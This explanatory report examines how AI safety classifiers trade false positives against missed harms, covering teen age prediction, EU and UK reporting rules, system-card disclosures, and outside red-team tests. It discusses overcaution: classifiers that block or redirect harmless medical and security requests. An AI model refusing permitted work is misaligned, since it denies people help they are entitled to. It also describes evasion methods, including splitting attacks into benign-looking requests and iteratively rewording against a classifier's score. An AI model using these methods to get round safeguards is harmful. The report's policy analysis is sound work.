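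When the system takes a minor for an adult, the minor and their family bear the error, usually without knowing it. A 15-year-old in this position has little reason to complain and may prefer the adult version. Adults who are taken for minors bear that error, but they can notice and correct it. When an updated prediction moves users into teen mode, OpenAI emails them and invites them to verify their age.

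This difference supports a fairly low threshold, as long as verification works. If 50 of the 75 misjudged adults verified their age, only 25 would remain restricted, close to the 20 adults restricted under the higher threshold before anyone verified. But those 25 would include people with no suitable document or camera and people with good reason to avoid identity checks. The 50 who verified would also have given up some privacy.

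OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, so putting a teenager in teen mode isn't enough by itself. Better age prediction could therefore reduce the harmful material a distressed 15-year-old sees and still not bring anyone to help.

### The lawsuits

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and defective design, among other claims. They want damages and a court order requiring better safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In June, Florida had become the first state to sue. British Columbia filed its case over Tumbler Ridge in a US federal court in September. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims from victims and families, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where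 much of the evidence is.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company broke consumer protection laws by harming children and misleading adults about ChatGPT's safety. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports Iowa's claims that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

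OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It wants states to adopt rules for the whole AI industry instead of singling out one company.

In a consumer protection claim, a state can argue that OpenAI publicly called ChatGPT safe while knowing that its safeguards failed in some conversations. Publishing error rates would weaken that argument for later failures, but it would also give plaintiffs evidence about how many failures OpenAI had accepted.

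### Weighing a death against a false alarm

A death can't be reversed, and the Raine complaint describes many chances to act. That justifies accepting many false alarms when the response is mild. Moving a conversation to a more careful model or asking a trained person to read it would have been reasonable long before the 377th flag. Human review intrudes on privacy, but far less than a call to a parent or the police.

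A low threshold is harder to justify when the response is harder to undo. A mistaken alert can expose a teenager to an abusive parent, and a mistaken police visit can become dangerous. These harms are much less visible than a death. Grieving families and state governments have sued OpenAI over cases it missed, while a teenager whose parents received a needless alert is unlikely to sue and may never learn what caused the alert. OpenAI therefore has a stronger legal incentive to send more alerts than to find out how many are wrong.

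## What laws, audits and company reports disclose about errors

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which of their classifiers' errors to make public. In the EU, social media platforms must report how accurate their automated moderation is under the Digital Services Act, which has applied to all the services it covers since February 2024. The main rules on advanced AI contain no similar requirement for harmless requests that a chatbot refuses.

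### The EU's duty to report error rates

Article 15 of the Act covers online services that moderate content, apart from small firms. At least once a year, each service must publish what it uses automation for, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards it applies. Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large must report every six months and give accuracy separately for each official EU language. Designation requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

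These 24 languages do not include Arabic or Hebrew, so this breakdown can't settle whether Meta still makes more mistakes on Palestinian posts.

At first, each platform chose its own format, which made the reports hard to compare. In November 2024, the Commission set common templates and reporting periods. Platforms had to collect data to fit the templates from July 2025, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026.

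Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. For each obligation, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so a platform could pass the Article 15 part of its audit even if a fifth of its removals were mistakes, as long as it reported that rate correctly.

### Why a reported error rate can look low

Platforms often count an automated removal as an error only if they reverse it after an appeal. This takes little extra work, because the appeals process already produces the data. But the count leaves out every mistake that the user didn't notice, didn't contest or couldn't persuade a reviewer to correct.

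In a hypothetical example, a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and a tenth of the removals in each language are mistakes.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed by mistake | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistaken removals that users appeal | 800 | 200 |
| Posts restored | 700 | 175 |
| Error rate based on appeals | 0.7% | 0.18% |
| Actual share of removals that were mistakes | 10% | 10% |
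| Harmful posts never detected | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The platform would report that its classifier was four times as accurate in B as in A, although B's speakers had as many posts removed by mistake. They may appeal less because the form is badly translated or because they expect to lose. The classifier also missed three times as many harmful posts in B as in A, and neither reported rate includes these misses.

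Dividing restored posts by appeals gives a very different figure. If another 900 people in A appealed correct removals, the platform would have restored 700 posts after 1,700 appeals, or 41%. That overstates the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

A better method is for reviewers to recheck a random sample of removals. A sample of 1,000 removals per language would measure a 10% error rate to within about two percentage points. Covering all 24 languages would take 24,000 judgements per report, which a company that removes millions of posts can afford. Measuring missed harm takes more judgements. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 1,000 posts still online would contain only about one violation.

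### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act has no separate category for chatbots. It applies to Grok within X, a designated platform, and the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026. AI answers in Google Search and Bing fall under those search engines' duties.

A standalone chatbot's position is less clear. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025. That is well above the 45 million threshold, but the stricter duties begin only after the Commission designates a service.

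Even designation might not lead a company to disclose false refusals, because the Act defines content moderation as action against information that users provide. A request that an input classifier blocks arguably fits this definition because the user wrote it, but an answer that an output classifier blocks fits poorly because the model wrote it. A company could plausibly report wrongly blocked requests and leave out wrongly blocked answers.

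The Act's right of complaint also fits chatbots poorly. Users of a platform have at least six months to contest a removal free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on their complaint entirely to software. But this right applies to services that spread users' content to the public, so it doesn't obviously help a biologist whose private question goes to a weaker model.

### Ofcom's balance of precision and recall

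Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, comes closer to regulating the threshold itself. Its codes of practice ask some services to detect known images of child sexual abuse by perceptual hash matching. Software reduces each image to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. Similar images get similar hashes, and the threshold is how close two hashes must be to count as a match. If it is too strict, the software misses cropped or edited copies, and if it is too loose, it flags innocent pictures.

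Ofcom tells providers to strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall, taking three factors into account:

- the risk of such images on the service, including what the provider knows about how common they are
- the proportion of detected content that is a false positive
- how effectively the provider's other checks identify false positives.

These factors are close to the inputs of the cost-ratio rule. The first combines the base rate with the harm of a miss. The third affects the harm of a false positive, since a mistake does far less damage if a reviewer catches it before anyone acts on it. But Ofcom gives no ratio, so two providers with the same evidence could choose quite different thresholds and both defend them.

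In June 2025, Ofcom proposed extending proactive detection to material such as previously unknown abuse images, terrorist content, fraud and encouragement of suicide. Some services would have to check whether suitable technology was accurate, effective and free of bias, and use it if it was. Hash matching can't recognise a new sentence that encourages suicide, so a classifier has to assess its meaning. People will disagree about which flags are mistakes more often than they do with hash matching.

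### Rules for frontier AI

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models. The largest of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and describe how outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not require developers to report how often their models refuse harmless requests.

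The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow its safety chapter must provide evidence that their safeguards work and withstand attack, but they likewise don't have to report how many harmless requests those safeguards block. A company could satisfy both the code and SB 53 while refusing every harmless question about virology. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for the two.

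The White House accord is too recent to judge. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could ask how many harmless requests each company's classifiers block, but the commitments Reuters described don't include that figure.

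### What the companies publish

Without a legal requirement to disclose, the main sources on chatbot classifiers are system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The table compares disclosures about classifiers for models released up to September 2026. Google's column comes from the paper by Kramár and colleagues. Newer cards have followed, including OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

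| | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 cybersecurity classifiers | OpenAI: biology and cybersecurity monitors, 2025 and February 2026 | Google: probe for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or curve | neither, only a "wider safety margin" | minimum recall for the topic classifiers, no curve | error weights and results for two settings |
| Recall | maximum score on Anthropic's test | 78% to 96%, depending on the monitor and test | 83.5% on test sets |
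| False positives | charts of block rates on sampled defensive work | precision of 24% to 74% on test sets | 0.97% on ordinary test prompts |
| Options after a block | weaker model, or apply for verification | weaker model, or apply for trusted access | not specified |

All three companies give some measure of recall, but none of these disclosures includes a false positive rate for all live traffic. Anthropic came close in January 2026, when its researchers estimated that a new system would refuse 0.05% of production queries. Anthropic has not given a comparable rate for the classifiers on Fable 5 or 5.1. Its launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, includes correct flags as well as false ones.

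Anthropic's charts for Fable 5.1 are the nearest substitute. One chart uses defensive sessions from earlier Opus models to estimate the false positive rate for one group of users on work such as patching known flaws and responding to attacks. Fable's users may experience a different rate, because people choose different models for different jobs.

Anthropic drew the conversations for a second chart, on searching for vulnerabilities, from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample excludes any conversation the probes missed. Readers can use the chart to compare how different models' classifiers treat known kinds of request, but not to find harm that the probes don't detect.

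A company could estimate its overall false positive rate by reviewing a sample of flagged requests. Suppose its classifiers flag 6,000 of ten million requests, and reviewers check a random 1,000 of the flags and find that 90% were harmless. The classifiers therefore flagged about 5,400 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 0.054%. If the company also recorded the language and subject of each request, it could repeat the calculation for Hindi speakers or for people asking about medicine. It would need larger samples for small groups, and a way to protect the privacy of the people whose conversations it checked.

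Anthropic and OpenAI use their verification programmes to decide what a person may do in future, not to review whether an earlier block was right, so the programmes don't serve as appeals. The companies also give less attention to harmless requests that are blocked than to harmful ones that get through. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July, it promised that a team would monitor key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. In the same announcement, it promised only further refinement for people whose harmless code the new classifier would flag.

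### Refusal tests that leave out the classifier

System cards often include a refusal rate for harmless prompts, which is usually very low. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and earlier models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, through the API | Harmless prompts refused, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
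| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available there |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so they measure how often the main model declines a request and exclude the classifiers. This explains why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have almost the same rate in the first column, although Anthropic put much stricter classifiers on Fable. It also explains how Fable 5 could refuse 0.01% of harmless prompts in this test but redirect nearly half of the consumer health questions in an outside test to a weaker model.

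The distinction is easy to miss. In its summary of the June system card, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in areas covered by its usage policy. A doctor deciding whether to use Fable 5 could have taken this to mean it would rarely refuse a medical question.

The pooled results could also hide differences between languages. If the prompts were split evenly among the seven languages, an overall rate of 0.34% could come from a rate of 2.4% in one language and zero in the other six.

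The test also shows that refusals are affected by the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on claude.ai, the share of harmful prompts to which Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from zero to 0.34%. The instructions reduced one error and increased the other, much as a lower threshold would. If a million requests resembled the test prompts and 1,000 of them were harmful, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 3,400 false refusals, or roughly 70 for each harmful answer prevented. Some of the prevented answers would have done little harm, because Anthropic graded strictly and counted as harmful some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

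OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult prompts, meaning that it handled unsafe requests better and also refused fewer harmless ones. Yet in SecureBio's biology test, with the safeguards on, Astra refused more harmless requests than Sol. Both results can be true, because OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests were not limited to biology and appear in the system card's chapter on the model's own safety. SecureBio's figure is more useful to a biologist.

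Testing only the complete product can hide a fault in the main model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with the biological classifiers on and off. In a test about evading biosecurity screening, an early variant rarely refused requests with the classifiers off, but the model refused them all with full production safeguards. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

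Developers could avoid these misunderstandings by running each set of harmless prompts twice, with and without the classifiers. The difference in refusals would show how many the classifiers add.

### What outside testers measured

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra is unusual because it counted both false positives and false negatives. Most outside testers of these safeguards have looked for ways to break them.

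Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged Fable 5's safeguards to be strong both before and after the July change. It does not mention any test of how many harmless requests either version blocked. An assessment of strength alone would not show whether the change affected one debugging session in 1,000 or one in ten.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested a wider range of properties, but its published work on these models doesn't fill the gap. Anthropic's June system card lists the institute's tests of cybersecurity ability and resistance to attack. OpenAI lists the institute's work on GPT-6 Astra under alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (how easily others can detect misbehaviour). Mowshowitz places the institute's tests of Fable 5.2 in the chapter on alignment.

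Private firms looked for weaknesses in Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers for Anthropic, but their results don't show how often the classifiers block legitimate work. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and reported that "refusal behavior was consistently restrictive in cyber tasks". Anthropic presents this as a success, but a security engineer doing legitimate work might object to it. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information from 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and succeeded with only two, both dual-use. Some defenders also ask dual-use questions, and the test doesn't show how many of them would have failed to get useful answers.

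Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's classifiers and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split an attack into smaller requests that looked defensive or educational, each of which Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, and in all four a less capable model supplied the critical steps. To stop these attempts earlier, the classifiers would have had to block requests that many honest programmers also make, or connect requests across separate conversations.

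Anthropic decided that these results didn't call for a stricter boundary. That judgement would have been easier to check if somebody had measured how often ordinary programmers send such requests. Outside testers who receive only attack tasks can recommend a lower threshold, but they can't estimate how many more harmless requests it would flag.

### Does secrecy protect the classifier?

The best reason for withholding figures is that publishing them might help attackers. Someone who knew a classifier's exact threshold could try to word harmful requests so that they pass. Both SB 53 and the EU code allow for this concern. Under SB 53, developers can redact published documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The EU code lets developers omit anything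 from their published summaries that would undermine their safeguards.

Knowing the threshold would do little to help an attacker. If Anthropic announced that Fable's cybersecurity threshold was 0.3, attackers still couldn't tell how close a request came to it, because they can't see the request's score. They would see only whether the request got through, as they do now. Anthropic's automated attacker receives the same feedback, so the company's robustness tests already allow for it.

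Scores for individual requests would help attackers far more than published averages. An attacker could change one phrase at a time, keep whatever lowered the score and continue until the request fell below the threshold. With an open guard model, anyone can do this on their own computer. A company can publish averages without helping attackers do this, as long as it keeps individual scores private.

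Outsiders can also measure many of the averages already, using only an account and a list of harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites testers who did this for Fable 5. A well-funded attacker could easily run such a test, but a patient or a small software company is unlikely to, so withholding the rate mainly keeps it from ordinary users.

The companies' own disclosures further weaken the case for secrecy. OpenAI published the recall of its cybersecurity reasoning monitor, from which an attacker could infer that more than one in five harmful prompts in a difficult test got past it. An attacker would find that more encouraging than learning how often the monitor stopped harmless prompts. Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% and cybersecurity interventions by about 60%, so attackers know roughly when and where it loosened the boundary. Users still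 don't know the starting rates, and a fall of 85% could be from 20% to 3% or from 2% to 0.3%.

Anthropic has also published the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on a programming benchmark. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Publishing the gap shows customers how much performance they may lose without helping attackers word their requests.

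Companies can describe a classifier in some detail even when its task is highly sensitive. OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The card has sections on demographic performance, precision in live use, known limitations and how OpenAI selected the version it launched. OpenAI covered these subjects publicly even though people who share such images have a strong motive to evade the classifier.

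Some figures do need to stay confidential. If a weapons classifier missed 5% of harmful requests in English and 22% in Hindi, attackers who saw those rates would know to use Hindi. Publishing the false positive rates for the same languages would be much safer.

| Information | How it could help an attacker | Sensible audience |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate, overall and by language or subject | little, since outsiders can estimate much of it | public |
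| Share of flags that reviewers find correct | little | public |
| Extra false refusals for each additional harmful request caught | little, if given as an average | public |
| Threshold on a private scale | little while scores stay hidden | public or auditors |
| Recall by language or attack method | shows where the classifier is weakest | auditors and government testers |
| Harmful requests the classifier currently misses | provides wording that works | the developer and trusted testers until fixed |
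| The score of each live request | lets an attacker improve a request step by step | the developer only |

A false refusal rate can still give attackers a little information. If a company reported that its classifier almost never interrupted chemists, an attacker might pose as one. But attackers already use professional cover stories, and the company could reduce the risk by reporting rates only for broad fields and waiting several months, until it had updated the classifier, to publish them.

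Companies also have motives for secrecy unrelated to attackers. Publishing a high false refusal rate could drive away customers, and a record of known errors could help someone suing the company. SB 53's redaction rules cover trade secrets but don't allow redaction just to avoid embarrassment, so a company relying on them would have to give a reason specific to the information it removed.

Any published error rate would need a fixed definition. Anthropic's September 2026 definition of a false positive could leave out harmless requests blocked on purpose, so a company would have to report separately how many harmless requests it refuses by policy and how many it refuses by mistake.
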